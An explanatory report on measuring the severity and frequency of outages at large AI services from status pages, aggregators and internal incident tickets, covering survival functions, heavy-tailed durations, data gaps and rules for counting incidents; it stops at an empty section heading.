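# Using the incident logs of large AI services to measure how severe failures are and how often severe ones occur

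## Incidents, severity and the distribution of severity

An incident log is a running record of events that a service's operator treats as departures from normal or safe operation. Companies that run large AI services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep these logs, as other large online services do, and publish part of them. For people outside the company, the published part is often the best available evidence of how severely the service can fail and how often severe failures occur. This evidence is hard to use because nobody compiled it for that purpose and it contains the fewest examples of the failures that matter most.

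### Who keeps the logs, and why

The public incident log of an AI service is its status page. On its page, OpenAI gives an uptime percentage for each component of its products, aggregated over all subscription tiers and models, and warns that an individual customer's availability may differ. The company opens an entry when something breaks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026), an entry from November 5, had a state ("Investigating"), a label ("Degraded performance"), two affected components and two timestamps in its first minutes, and nothing else. Readers of Anthropic's *Incident History* can sign up for an email whenever the company creates, updates or resolves an incident. Both companies write for customers deciding whether to wait, retry or use something else.

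Internal incident logs exist to help engineers fix faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the incident system of Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its cloud customers. A ticket opens in that system when a monitor or a person detects a fault. The ticket tracks the fault as it is assigned to a team, diagnosed and mitigated, and it records the engineers' discussion, the root cause and a severity tag.

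Contracts are another reason to keep records. A service agreement promises a certain availability, and *A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"* (2014) points out that without an accurate distribution of outage durations, the extent of a provider's breach and the compensation it owes are difficult to compute. Where a statute requires an operator to report serious incidents, a regulator also reads the records, and the wording of the statute determines what the operator must record.

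None of these purposes is statistical. An engineer who has restored the service has little reason to correct the start time on the ticket, and a customer gains nothing from a notice about a fault that ended before anyone noticed it. Uncorrected times and missing notices don't harm the people who use the log day to day, but they bias estimates of frequency.

### Terms

An *incident* is an event that an operator records as a departure from normal service or safe behaviour. For example, International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported that on December 1, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident for the dashboards where customers view their usage, while requests to the models still worked.

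An *outage* is a period in which a service is unavailable to all of its users (a major or full outage) or to some of them (a partial outage). On November 13, 2026, Anthropic's status page showed a major outage for the Claude chatbot and partial outages for its coding tool and developer console, according to Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), a study of the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, instead counts an outage as major when most users experience it. At Microsoft, several incidents with a common cause escalate into a single outage. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) found an average of 9.36 incidents per outage across 18 of the company's systems. Incident counts from different companies may therefore not be in the same unit.

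*Severity* is the amount of loss or harm that an incident causes. For example, an hour in which every request fails is more severe than an hour in which one request in ten fails. Operators usually express severity as a ranked label. The examples below use duration as an imperfect stand-in because anyone can read it off a status page. Chen and colleagues found that incidents with the lowest severity tag took the longest to mitigate, much longer than high-severity ones, because engineers leave minor faults for later.

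A *harmful failure* is an incident in which the service runs but its output or actions cause harm or could have caused it. At Microsoft, for instance, a faulty content filter sometimes let harmful text through to users while the service returned answers without errors.

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which incidents could have happened, measured in requests, users or hours. A service with twice as many incidents as last year but ten times as many requests now fails less often per request. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose to nearly ten times the level of the GPT-3.5 period, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the arrival of millions of users. Without a figure for usage, nobody can tell from that increase whether the services became less reliable.

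### Three questions

People easily confuse three questions: how often incidents happen, how severe a typical one is, and how often a very severe one happens. The same log can support a good answer to one and almost no answer to another. In late October 2026, an earlier International Business Times article with the same headline, *Is ChatGPT Down?*, included figures from the monitoring service IsDown that bear on all three. Over 90 days, OpenAI had 45 incidents with a median duration of just under two hours, and one was a major outage.

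Over the 90 days, an incident occurred every two days on average, and half ended within two hours. These figures are based on 45 incidents, but the estimate of how often major outages occur is based on only one. If major outages occur independently at a constant rate, one in 90 days is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one in about ten years to five or six every 90 days. Data on more ordinary incidents would not narrow that range without an assumption about how ordinary and extreme incidents are related.

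### Ten invented outages

Suppose a service had ten outages in a year, lasting 6, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 80, 144 and 600 minutes. The *survival function*, S(x), is the share of outages that lasted longer than x. Four of the ten outages lasted longer than 40 minutes, so S(40) = 4/10 = 0.4.

| x (minutes) | Outages longer than x | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.2 |
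| 160 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 |

S(x) starts at 1, because every outage lasts longer than zero minutes, and it can only fall as x grows. The median outage duration is the x at which S(x) passes 0.5. For very long outages, multiplying S(x) at a large x by the number of outages per year gives the number per year that last longer than x. Here there are 10 outages a year and 10 × S(160) = 1, so one outage a year lasts more than 160 minutes.

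The ten durations add up to 1,000 minutes, so the mean is 100 minutes. The median is 35 minutes, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 30 and 40. Eight of the ten outages were shorter than the mean. If the longest outage had lasted 1,600 minutes and the others were unchanged, the total would be 2,000 minutes and the mean would double to 200, but the median would still be 35. Without the longest outage, the mean would be 44 minutes and the median 30.

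Real logs show the same gap between mean and median. Chu and colleagues report that ChatGPT incidents took a mean of 3.64 hours to resolve and a median of 1.32 hours, while Claude incidents took a mean of 3.16 hours and a median of 0.93 hours. The comparison between the two services therefore depends on the summary used, since ChatGPT's incidents took about 42% longer than Claude's by the median but only 15% longer by the mean.

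The median is steady because it ignores how long the long outages were. The total time lost therefore has to be calculated from the mean, by multiplying it by the number of outages. But the mean is unreliable for detecting change. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič for Google, uses simulations to show that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions and analyzing trends.

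Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post whose author says he is no statistician, illustrates the problem with a small experiment. He drew 25 invented incidents for each month from a fixed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The first twelve monthly averages began below five minutes, rose to about twelve, fell again over the following months and jumped at the end of the year. A manager would have seen a setback, a recovery and a collapse, but the changes were due to chance alone. The distribution is an extreme choice (with a slightly heavier tail its mean would be infinite), so the averages from a real log probably vary less than these did.

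### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution holds the rare, very severe incidents. A tail is *heavy* when S(x) falls more slowly at large x than an exponential curve. If outage durations follow an exponential curve, the same fraction of the outages still running ends each hour. In the usual heavy-tailed curves, that fraction shrinks over time, so the longer an outage has lasted, the less likely it is to end within the next hour.

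Averages make it easy to underestimate how much the shape of the distribution matters. Surfing Complexity compared two distributions of incident length, one light-tailed and one heavy-tailed, that both had a mean of 15 minutes. Under the light-tailed distribution, the probability of an incident of 100 minutes is on the order of 10⁻⁴⁷, so it effectively never happens. Under the heavy-tailed one, the probability is on the order of 10⁻⁵, and about one incident in 200 lasts longer than 100 minutes.

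Under a heavy tail, a few events can make up most of the total loss. In the ten invented outages, the longest accounts for 60% of the lost time and the longest two for 74%. An outage of 600 minutes loses as much time as sixty outages of 10 minutes, and long outages are not rare enough to offset that difference. Chu and colleagues' figures for Anthropic suggest a similar pattern. Incidents that lasted over a day were 7.69% of the total, and the mean time to resolve was 2.70 hours, so the day-long incidents must contribute at least 1.85 of those hours, or about two-thirds. However, the published numbers are barely consistent. Even if every incident had lasted only the shortest time that the published breakdown allows, the mean would be about 2.5 hours, and it is implausible that the actual durations would add only about 0.2 hours to that. The share of day-long incidents may be too high, so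 it would be safer to recompute it from the data that Chu and colleagues released before using it.

There is little doubt that most incidents are short and a few last much longer. A talk published by IT Revolution described this shape in almost 10,000 incidents from the VOID, a database of incident reports from many companies. Opinions differ on how heavy the tail of long incidents is. *measuring incidents* treats outage durations as close to lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and notes that the Cyentia Institute found the same for losses from security breaches. The Surfing Complexity post states a belief that durations follow a power law, and says plainly that it offers no evidence for this. Under a power law, each doubling of the duration removes the same fraction of the remaining outages, as in the table above between 40 and 160 minutes, where every doubling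 halves S(x). Under a lognormal curve, each doubling eventually removes a larger fraction than the one before. Both curves could fit the same ten points closely and still give very different estimates of how often to expect a three-day outage.

Future outages may last longer than the longest one in the log. In the example, S(600) = 0 is true of the ten recorded outages but need not hold for the service. If outages occur independently and under unchanged conditions, each of the first eleven is equally likely to be the longest, so the next outage has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new record. The chance that at least one of the next ten exceeds 600 minutes is one-half. These chances are the same for light and heavy tails, but the amount by which a new record exceeds the old one differs. Under a light tail, it is usually small. If instead the halving in the table continued indefinitely, one outage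 in forty would last longer than 640 minutes, and half of those that passed 600 minutes would also pass 1,200.

### The order of work

Estimating how often severe failures occur takes six steps. The first is to choose a log whose coverage suits the question, since a status page and an internal ticket system record different events. The second is to count the incidents, which requires a rule for what makes one incident and for when it starts and ends. The third is to grade each incident by a measure of severity that can be added and compared. The fourth is to fit a curve to the severe end of the distribution, so that the estimate can cover events larger than any in the log. The fifth is to correct the result for incidents missing from the log and for growth and change in the service. The sixth is to test the result on outages that were not used in the fit. For example, a curve fitted to the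 first two years of a log should roughly predict the number of long outages in the third.

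## Choosing a log: what public and internal records contain

Entries on public status pages follow much the same format at every large AI company. The ChatGPT outage of April 10, 2024, is a convenient example because OpenAI filled in every part of the record, which it rarely does. Chu and colleagues reconstruct the outage step by step. It happened nine days after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without an account and was the first major incident after that change.

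### A status-page record, field by field

An entry has a title, a series of timestamped posts and a list of the affected components. Each post has a status word and one or two sentences. The official entry, OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2024), uses Pacific daylight time. The posts follow, with times converted to UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Status | What OpenAI posted |
|---|---|---|
| 17:56 | Investigating | It was looking into elevated errors in ChatGPT |
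| 18:39, 19:03, 19:45 | Update | It was still investigating |
| 20:10 | Update | Some users might also see unexpected error messages |
| 20:39 | Identified | It had found the source and was working on a fix |
| 20:49 | Monitoring | Errors were falling after the fix |
| 20:56 | Resolved | The fix had worked; start and end of the outage |
| April 18, 00:01 | Postmortem | Cause, course and planned changes |

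Chu and colleagues calculate from these times that investigating took 2 hours 43 minutes, repairing 10 minutes and checking 7 minutes. The time to resolve is the sum of these, here three hours. The investigation took about four times as long as the ChatGPT average of 0.65 hours.

These periods are based on when OpenAI posted, which may not match when its engineers did each step of the work. According to the postmortem, a service that manages one of ChatGPT's server clusters ran out of memory. The team moved traffic to a healthy cluster, which then failed too. The team also limited incoming requests, which caused many users to get a misleading error message. Since OpenAI mentioned unexpected error messages at 20:10, the team was probably already limiting traffic half an hour before it announced that it had found the source. If so, the repair took much longer than ten minutes. Chu and colleagues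 exclude "update" posts from their analysis because operators seem to use them only to show that they are still working on the problem. Excluding them doesn't change the time to resolve, but here it removes the only post that helps date the first repair attempts.

The text of a post can also give times. When OpenAI closed the incident, it wrote that the outage had run from about 11:00 am to 1:43 pm "PST". In Pacific standard time, the outage would have ended 47 minutes after the post announcing its end, so OpenAI must have meant daylight time. The outage then lasted 163 minutes, from about 18:00 to 20:43 UTC, while the posts span 180 minutes. The stated start is four minutes later than the first post about the outage, though "about" may account for the difference.

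The entry has no field for the number of users affected or requests that failed. The postmortem describes the extent only as "a large portion of requests". For most incidents, an outsider can estimate how long the trouble lasted but has only a coarse label for how much of the service it disrupted.

### The outage calendar and the incident reports

A status page contains two separate series, an outage calendar and a set of incident reports. The calendar has a cell for each day and service, and hovering over a cell shows the minutes of partial and major outage that day. Each incident report has text and timestamps. Chu and colleagues collected both series with a program that controls a web browser.

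Outage calendars and incident reports each include events that the other omits, because operators record the state of a component separately from their reports on incidents. The data feed behind Anthropic's status page lists components and incidents separately. A component can be operational, degraded, partly out, fully out or under maintenance, but the page's calendar has colors only for partial and major outages (Anthropic, 2026). A fault that only slows the service therefore gets a report but does not appear on the calendar. Conversely, Chu and colleagues found outages on the calendars for which the operator had published no report.

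The outage calendar and the incident reports give very different totals. For ChatGPT between February 2023 and August 2024, Chu and colleagues count 70 outages in the calendar, lasting 5,185 minutes (about 86 hours), and 157 incidents in the reports. If the mean of 3.64 hours to resolve holds for all 157, the incidents were open for about 570 hours in total, more than six times as long as the calendar's outages lasted. Much of the extra time must come from faults that fell short of an outage and from the checking period after a fix. Treating total time to resolve as downtime would therefore greatly overstate how long ChatGPT was down.

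The calendar is the better source for total downtime, but it does not reliably show how long each outage lasted. A daily total of two hours could be one outage or four, and an outage that runs past midnight appears on two days. Estimates of how often very long outages occur therefore have to start from the incident reports.

### How complete the reports are

Chu and colleagues' dataset covers eight services from three companies, up to August 31, 2024. Four are OpenAI's (its API, ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E and the Playground, where developers try out models), three are Anthropic's (its API, Claude and the developer console), and one is Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas. The calendars go back 43 months for OpenAI's API but only 14 for Anthropic's services and 11 for Character.AI. The dataset holds 365 incident reports from OpenAI, 141 from Anthropic and 36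 from Character.AI, for a total of 542. The researchers excluded five reports whose statuses were out of order and classified the remaining 537 by the statuses they contained.

Only 77 reports, or 14%, had exactly the four statuses from "investigating" to "resolved". Another 12 had these four and a postmortem. The most common pattern, in 24% of reports, skipped "identified", so readers never learned when the company found the fault. A further 20% had only "investigating" and "resolved".

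Missing early posts affect duration measurements most. About 30% of the 542 reports have no "investigating" post. For these, Chu and colleagues measure from the earliest available post, which makes the time to resolve too short. Sixty-two reports contain only a "resolved" post, so their durations can't be calculated from post times. An analyst can drop these reports or look for a duration in the text, but should not record their durations as zero.

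Thirty-three reports, about 6%, have a postmortem. OpenAI wrote 29 of these (8% of its reports) and Anthropic wrote two (1%). Companies reserve full accounts for significant incidents, so public postmortems cover the causes of a small and unusually serious set of incidents. They are useful for understanding how a severe outage develops, but not for estimating what share of all incidents comes from, say, software updates.

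The operators also decide which faults to report. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research suggesting that public reports capture the most visible failures, since social media makes those hard to hide. The argument is convincing for a three-hour outage of ChatGPT and much weaker for a fault that a few hundred customers notice.

### Official status pages in 2026

Status pages now give more detail about where a fault occurred but often less about what happened. In April 2024, OpenAI listed the affected component as "ChatGPT". By March 2026, it had divided ChatGPT into 12 components and its APIs into another 12 (OpenAI, 2026). An entry from February 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations* (2026), lists one of these components, "Conversations", with the label "Degraded performance". Other entries in this layout are labeled "Partial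 outage" or "Full outage".

The newer entries contain little detail. OpenAI's *Users would have experienced various conversation errors and connectivity issues* (2025), from December 1, 2025, has three posts that match those of the February entry word for word. In them, OpenAI reported that it was investigating, then that it had applied the mitigation, and finally that all services had recovered. Neither entry includes a cause. OpenAI promised a detailed root cause analysis of a May 22, 2025 incident within five business days, but eight months later the entry, *Elevated error rates* (2025), still had none. OpenAI may have published the analysis elsewhere.

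The status labels need checking against the text of the posts. On February 6, 2025, a full outage that affected seven components went from first post to resolution in nine minutes, and in OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT, Sora, and API* (2025) a post labeled "Investigating" announces a full recovery. In OpenAI's *Some User May Experience Issues Loading Conversation History* (2025), the first "Identified" post comes nearly three and a half hours after "Investigating" and states that OpenAI was still implementing the mitigation, so OpenAI had evidently found the cause some time before that post.

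Older incidents now appear in the new layout too, and their fields don't always fit it. The title of OpenAI's *Partial outage across ChatGPT and the API* (2023) names two products, but the only component listed is the Playground. A program that selects ChatGPT incidents by component would miss this one. The entry also moves from "Monitoring" back to "Identified" when the service fails again, so a program that allows each status only once would miss the second failure.

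Time zones can also cause errors. OpenAI's older entries, such as *Chat history failing to load for some users* (2024), mark their posts as Pacific time, but the newer layout shows no zone. The text of OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) puts the errors between 9:50 and 10:45 am Pacific time. Its "Resolved" post is timed at 6:31 pm, which makes sense only if the new layout's times are in UTC. Before merging the old and new records, researchers can use entries whose text names a zone to check the timestamps.

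Anthropic's list of components has grown as well. The 2025 dataset includes three Anthropic services. On August 26, 2026, Anthropic listed six, each with its uptime for the previous 90 days. Uptime ranged from 99.36% for claude.ai, equivalent to nearly 14 hours of complete outage, to 100% for its government service. By mid-November, Anthropic had added three cloud platforms run with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A rise in the number of components with incidents may partly reflect the longer list.

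The most useful addition in Anthropic's log is the start and end of the impact, which Anthropic states in the text of some incidents. It did so for five of the eight incidents it closed on its page for the first half of November 2026. Durations calculated from the times of the posts can be too long or too short. On November 8, errors on one model lasted 14 minutes, from 08:18 to 08:32 UTC, but the posts ran for 26 minutes, from 08:28 to 08:54. A problem with signing in through Apple lasted 66 hours by the stated times but about 61 by the posts, because Anthropic took almost seven hours to open the incident. Anthropic stated no start or end for the broad failure of November 13, which affected claude.ai, the API and the coding tool together, so its duration can only be estimated from the posts.

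A program can read most of this from the data feed without scraping the page. For each incident, Anthropic's feed gives the impact level, the full text of every update, and the times when the company opened the incident record, began monitoring and marked the incident resolved. Each update has a creation time and a display time, and an analyst should save both in case they differ. The feed has no fields for the stated start and end of impact, so the analyst has to get them from the update text.

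### Microsoft's internal tickets

Internal logs contain far more events than public records. Chen and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of tickets about generative AI services in Microsoft's incident system between June 2020 and February 2024. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026), researchers who collected the public incident history of Azure, Microsoft's entire cloud, obtained only 127 reports for 2019 to 2024. The internal tickets include false alarms and minor faults, so the two counts measure very different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that Microsoft concealed outages.

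Chen and colleagues found the relevant tickets by taking incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved and checking which service each belonged to. Because other teams sometimes handle faults in AI services, they also searched the titles for words such as "OpenAI", "GPT" and "LLM". For close reading they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause analysis and removed false alarms. Requiring a root cause analysis favors faults that someone managed to explain. If unexplained faults are more often unusual or long, as seems plausible, the reported share of incidents due to each cause underrepresents the incidents that are hardest to predict.

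Two of the researchers labeled the incidents by hand. They used 40% of the incidents to develop the categories, 20% to look for categories they had missed, and the last 40% to measure how well they agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.93 for causes, 0.92 for symptoms and 0.89 for mitigations. They reported the best of several rounds, so two new readers would probably agree somewhat less.

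Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operator errors 12.7%. By symptom, half were degraded performance and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned wrong output without an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. These faults can occur without changing availability figures, and internal tickets are one of the few places where anyone counts them.

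Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, study a narrower set, 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. They combined the tickets with postmortems, live performance data and the instructions that on-call engineers follow, compiling the data by hand and checking it with engineers. Two raters tested a draft of the labeling rules on a fifth of the incidents, then five engineers labeled about 31 each. Relabeling 31 incidents gave an agreement score (kappa) of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

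Failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and answers requests, caused 94 of the 156 incidents (60%). Timeouts made up 40% of these and exhausted resources 29%. Infrastructure caused 31 incidents (20%), model configuration caused 25 (16%), and operational failures, such as faulty alerts or rollouts, caused six (4%). In total, 150 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a particular model. In 75 incidents, engineers took no action beyond monitoring.

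These cause shares are not comparable with the earlier ones, even though both come from Microsoft, because the two groups classify causes differently. An engine share of 60% in 2025 is therefore not evidence that engines became less reliable after 2024. Ranganathan and colleagues count a timeout under heavy load as an engine failure, while Chen and colleagues treat slow or failing requests as a symptom whose cause might be a shortage of capacity or a badly set limit. For mixed cases, Ranganathan and colleagues choose the cause that appears earliest in the incident summary, and Chen and colleagues choose the category that stands out most in the incident and the engineers' discussion.

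Microsoft's severity scale in this system runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. Ranganathan and colleagues analyze only severities 2 and 2.5, so their "high-severity" sample contains no incidents from the top of the scale. They explain why they left out less severe incidents but don't mention levels 0 and 1. Either the platform had no incidents at those levels in the three months or the study doesn't cover them.

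Confidentiality removes much of the data an estimate needs. Chen and colleagues hide the number of incidents and give mitigation times in an unspecified unit. Generative AI incidents took 1.12 units on average and others 0.65, a difference of about 70%, but a unit could be an hour or a day. Ranganathan and colleagues publish counts and hours but no raw records. They report only the 50th and 75th percentiles of mitigation time because they consider extreme outliers less useful in daily operations. They disclose that the volume of generated text, a measure of exposure, grew by a factor of 1.27 from April to June, but they don't disclose the volume itself. Outsiders can't use either study to calculate a failure rate per request or the shape of the tail of the mitigation-time distribution.

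### Crowd reports and aggregators

User reports don't depend on the operator's decision to post. Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, plots the number of reports over time. Chu and colleagues compared this curve with OpenAI's posts for the outage of April 10, 2024. Reports rose above their normal level at around 17:30 UTC, 26 minutes before OpenAI's first post and half an hour before the start time OpenAI later gave. They climbed to a peak, fluctuated around it until the fix reached more users, and then fell sharply.

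Such a curve helps date the start and end of a large outage. Its height means little, because the number of reports depends on how many people use the service at that hour, how many know the website and how many bother to complain. A thousand reports about ChatGPT can't represent the same share of users as a thousand about a small coding tool. A fault in a user's own network may also prompt a complaint. Chu and colleagues didn't analyze user reports for their other incidents, and they knew of no peer-reviewed study of language model services that had used such reports.

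Status aggregators copy official status pages from many companies into one format, and some add other signals, such as user reports. StatusGator lists a fault that stopped Claude users from loading their conversations for about ten minutes. It detected the fault from user reports, and Anthropic never acknowledged it. Such entries may be incidents missing from the official log, though user reports alone are weak evidence.

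The copied entries contain changes and mistakes. IsDown's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2024) labels the April 10 outage "Major". That word isn't in the text of OpenAI's entry, though it may come from the page's underlying data. Pingoru's *Elevated conversation errors for ChatGPT* (2026) lists 21:59 UTC as both the start and the end of an incident and leaves the duration blank, although the first post in its timeline is from 20:11. Based on the posts, the duration is 1 hour 48 minutes. Some entries, such as IsDown's *API Error Rates* (2026), open with an AI-written summary, which isn't independent evidence of what happened.

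Aggregators also publish statistics that official pages lack. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) gives the share of hours in which Anthropic had at least one incident open, whatever its severity. The share was 52% in June 2026, with 48 incidents, and 18% in July, with 54. The number of incidents hardly changed, so a few long-running entries probably account for June's higher share. A minor problem left open for a week raises the share as much as a week-long outage does, so the share does not measure downtime, though it is easily misread that way. Two versions of Pingoru's history also give different totals, one of 265 incidents and the other of 166 outages. Aggregators are useful for finding incidents, but the numbers should come from the official entries.

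### Extracting fields with language models

Reading thousands of incident reports by hand is slow, but their text often contains facts that aren't recorded in a separate field. In a 2026 work-in-progress paper, Chu, Ilager and colleagues tested whether language models can do the reading. They collected 3,087 public incident reports from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Two annotators independently labeled a sample of 460, and a third settled the disagreements. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then extracted fields such as the service, location, start and end times, and time zone.

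For most fields, the score was the share of answers that exactly matched the human label. Averaged over these fields, the best combination of model and prompt reached 95% on Amazon's reports, 81% on Microsoft's and 77% on Google's. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt usually helped, but it made some models worse at sorting services into categories. Even one of the most expensive combinations cost only about two cents per report.

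The averages obscure errors in start times, the field that matters most for severity. Start times were correct for up to 96% of Amazon's reports and all of Microsoft's, but for only about 26% to 65% of Google's, depending on the model and prompt. End-time accuracy on Google's reports reached 88%. Calculating a duration requires both times, so at most about two-thirds of the durations from Google's reports would be based on correct times. An exact-match score also doesn't distinguish a start time that is off by a minute from one that is off by a day, a difference that matters greatly for a heavy-tailed quantity like duration.

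Long incidents can also be measured wrongly, because the template that Chu, Ilager and colleagues print for Amazon's reports has the model return clock times in hours, minutes and seconds, without a date. An outage from 10:00 on Monday to 14:00 on Wednesday would be recorded as four hours instead of 52. Anyone who adapts the method should ask for full dates and check every long incident by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them. The models tested are no longer current. Newer ones may read times better, but their accuracy needs to be measured again on the reports being studied. None of the 3,087 reports came from an AI company's status page, and OpenAI's recent entries, with their three stock sentences, contain little information for any model to extract.

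### What each source can measure

An outsider who wants to know how often severe outages occur will usually build the list of events from official incident reports. The text of those reports can give stated start and end times, the calendar can show which incidents included downtime, and crowd reports can help check the largest incidents. Someone inside the company should start from the tickets and connect them to data on failed requests.

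| Source | Can measure | Cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outage calendar | Minutes of partial and major outage per day and service | Length of single outages; causes; faults short of an outage |
| Official incident reports | Number of published incidents; time between posts; sometimes the stated period of impact | Share of requests that failed; faults that the operator didn't post |
| Public postmortems | Cause and course of individual, mostly serious incidents | How common each cause is among all incidents |
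| Internal tickets, with full access | Time from onset to mitigation; causes; failed requests, if linked to performance data | Faults that neither a monitor nor a person noticed |
| Published studies of internal tickets | Shares of causes and symptoms within the selected incidents | Failures per request; frequency of the longest incidents |
| Crowd reports | Approximate start and end of faults that many users notice | Causes; share of users who had trouble; faults that few people notice |
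| Status aggregators | Incidents across many companies in one format; some faults missing from official pages | Reliable totals or durations without a check against the official entry |

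## Deciding what counts as one incident and when it starts and ends

On April 28, 2026, users could not reach the Claude chatbot, and errors rose on Anthropic's API. The company opened one status entry, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026), which lists six affected services. An analyst could count one incident by status entry or six by affected service. Counting by cause would require knowing whether all six services failed for the same reason.

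### Entry, service or cause

What should count as one incident depends on the question. A customer who uses only the API needs a count of the incidents that affected the API. Someone estimating how often severe outages occur needs one row per cause, because the usual statistical methods assume that rows are independent, and rows from the same failure are not.

Operators seldom publish causes, so the status entry is usually the closest substitute, though entries and causes don't always match one to one. For example, Mint reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each opened an entry on November 12, 2026, for connector trouble that Anthropic traced to Microsoft 365.

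Counting an incident once for each service it affected multiplies the total by the average number of services per incident. In the data to August 2024, Chu and colleagues report that 57.6% of OpenAI's incidents affected one of its four services, 31.4% two, 2.7% three and 8.2% all four. At Anthropic, 12.8% affected one service, 15.4% two and 71.8% all three. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 100 OpenAI incidents would be counted as about 160, and 100 Anthropic incidents as about 260.

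However, these percentages probably overstate how many incidents affected several services, because they seem to come from a table with one row for each service an incident affected. The counts behind them add up to 439 for OpenAI and 234 for Anthropic, but the companies published only 365 and 141 reports. Every count for incidents affecting two services is even, every count for three services is a multiple of three, and the count for four is a multiple of four. The probability of this pattern arising by chance is about 1 in 10,000. Dividing each count by its number of services gives 335 incidents for OpenAI and 104 for Anthropic. Both totals are below the number of published reports, perhaps because some reports name no service.

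| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Affected one service, as published | 57.6% | 12.8% |
| Affected one service, corrected | 75.5% | 28.8% |
| Affected every service, as published | 8.2% | 71.8% |
| Affected every service, corrected | 2.7% | 53.8% |
| Services per incident, as published | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| Services per incident, corrected | 1.31 | 2.25 |

On either version, counting by service inflates Anthropic's total far more than OpenAI's. With the corrected figures, OpenAI has 3.2 times as many incidents as Anthropic but only 1.9 times as many rows. (Neither ratio compares reliability, since OpenAI's reports go back two years further.)

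Long incidents are also counted several times, once for each service they affect. The percentages that Chu and colleagues give for the durations of Anthropic's incidents all match whole numbers of rows out of 234, so the 7.69% that lasted over a day are 18 rows. If each incident affected three services, those 18 rows describe only six incidents.

### Merging and splitting

IsAIDownNow, an independent website that tracks AI services, opens an incident when a service stops looking normal or its operator posts an official incident. It closes the incident once everything has been back to normal for 15 minutes. The rule doesn't depend on whether two faults are related.

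Under this rule, IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) is a single record lasting 115 hours and 6 minutes, from 07:12 UTC on November 14 to 02:18 on November 19. The summary lists one official incident, a fault in signing up with Apple on the Claude iOS app, but the timeline contains posts from five official incidents. Anthropic's page confirms the first three rows below, and the times in the last two come from the posts that IsAIDownNow quotes.

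| Official incident | First post (UTC) | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up with Apple on iOS | Nov 14, 07:11 | Affected users for 66 hours, until Nov 16, 18:31 |
| Errors on two Claude models | Nov 16, 07:49 | Affected users for 73 minutes, until 08:45 |
| Claude unable to join meetings | Nov 16, 15:10 | Still open on Nov 18, 01:30 |
| Signing in with Apple on claude.ai and iOS | Nov 17, 18:56 | Cause identified; end unknown |
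| Editing through the Google Docs connector | Nov 18, 01:14 | Fix deployed by 01:41 |

The incidents overlapped, so the tracker never went 15 minutes without an open entry. The model errors began and ended while the sign-up entry was still open, and the meetings entry had been open for almost five hours when Anthropic closed the sign-up entry at 19:52 on November 16.

Of the five incidents, Anthropic describes only the model errors as affecting its API. But the record lists the API as affected, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the API had problems for nearly five days. The record also continues for almost 56 hours after the end of the fault it is named after.

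Ten days later the tracker again merged separate problems into one incident, and its separate series for the API shows the effect. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lasts 164 hours and 37 minutes. It starts with an add-in that disappeared from Microsoft Office for some users and includes errors on two models, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The API series leaves out the add-in and records the model errors as two incidents, one of 32 minutes for Haiku (*Anthropic API problems on 24 November 2026*) and one of 16 minutes for Fable (*Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026*). The tracker applied the same rule to the same official posts in both series, but the first has one incident of almost seven days and the API series has two that total 48 minutes.

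Adding the two series together can also produce the opposite error, counting one incident twice. On November 23, errors on many models lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, and the tracker recorded them in both *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* and *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026*. IsDown also recorded an August 20, 2026 fault in Google connectors twice. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Google connectors* (2026) lists it under "Anthropic" with a duration of 31 minutes, and IsDown (2026) lists it under "Claude" with posts 29 minutes apart.

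Official entries also need some merging and splitting. On April 25, 2026, Anthropic closed an entry about errors on its Opus 4.7 model and opened another with the same title about six minutes later. The day before, it had put three separate "blips" of the same model into one entry. Counting entries gives two incidents in the first case and one in the second, though the faults may have been similar.

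The maximum gap allowed between failures counted as one outage can change the length of the largest outages. According to its posts, Anthropic had a login failure on November 13 from 09:58 to 11:58 UTC and a broad failure 71 minutes later, from 13:09 to 15:38. If an analyst merges failures less than an hour apart, these are two outages of about two and two and a half hours. If the limit is two hours, they are one outage of 5 hours and 40 minutes. Anthropic gave no cause for either failure, so its posts don't show whether they were one incident or two.

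### Why published totals differ

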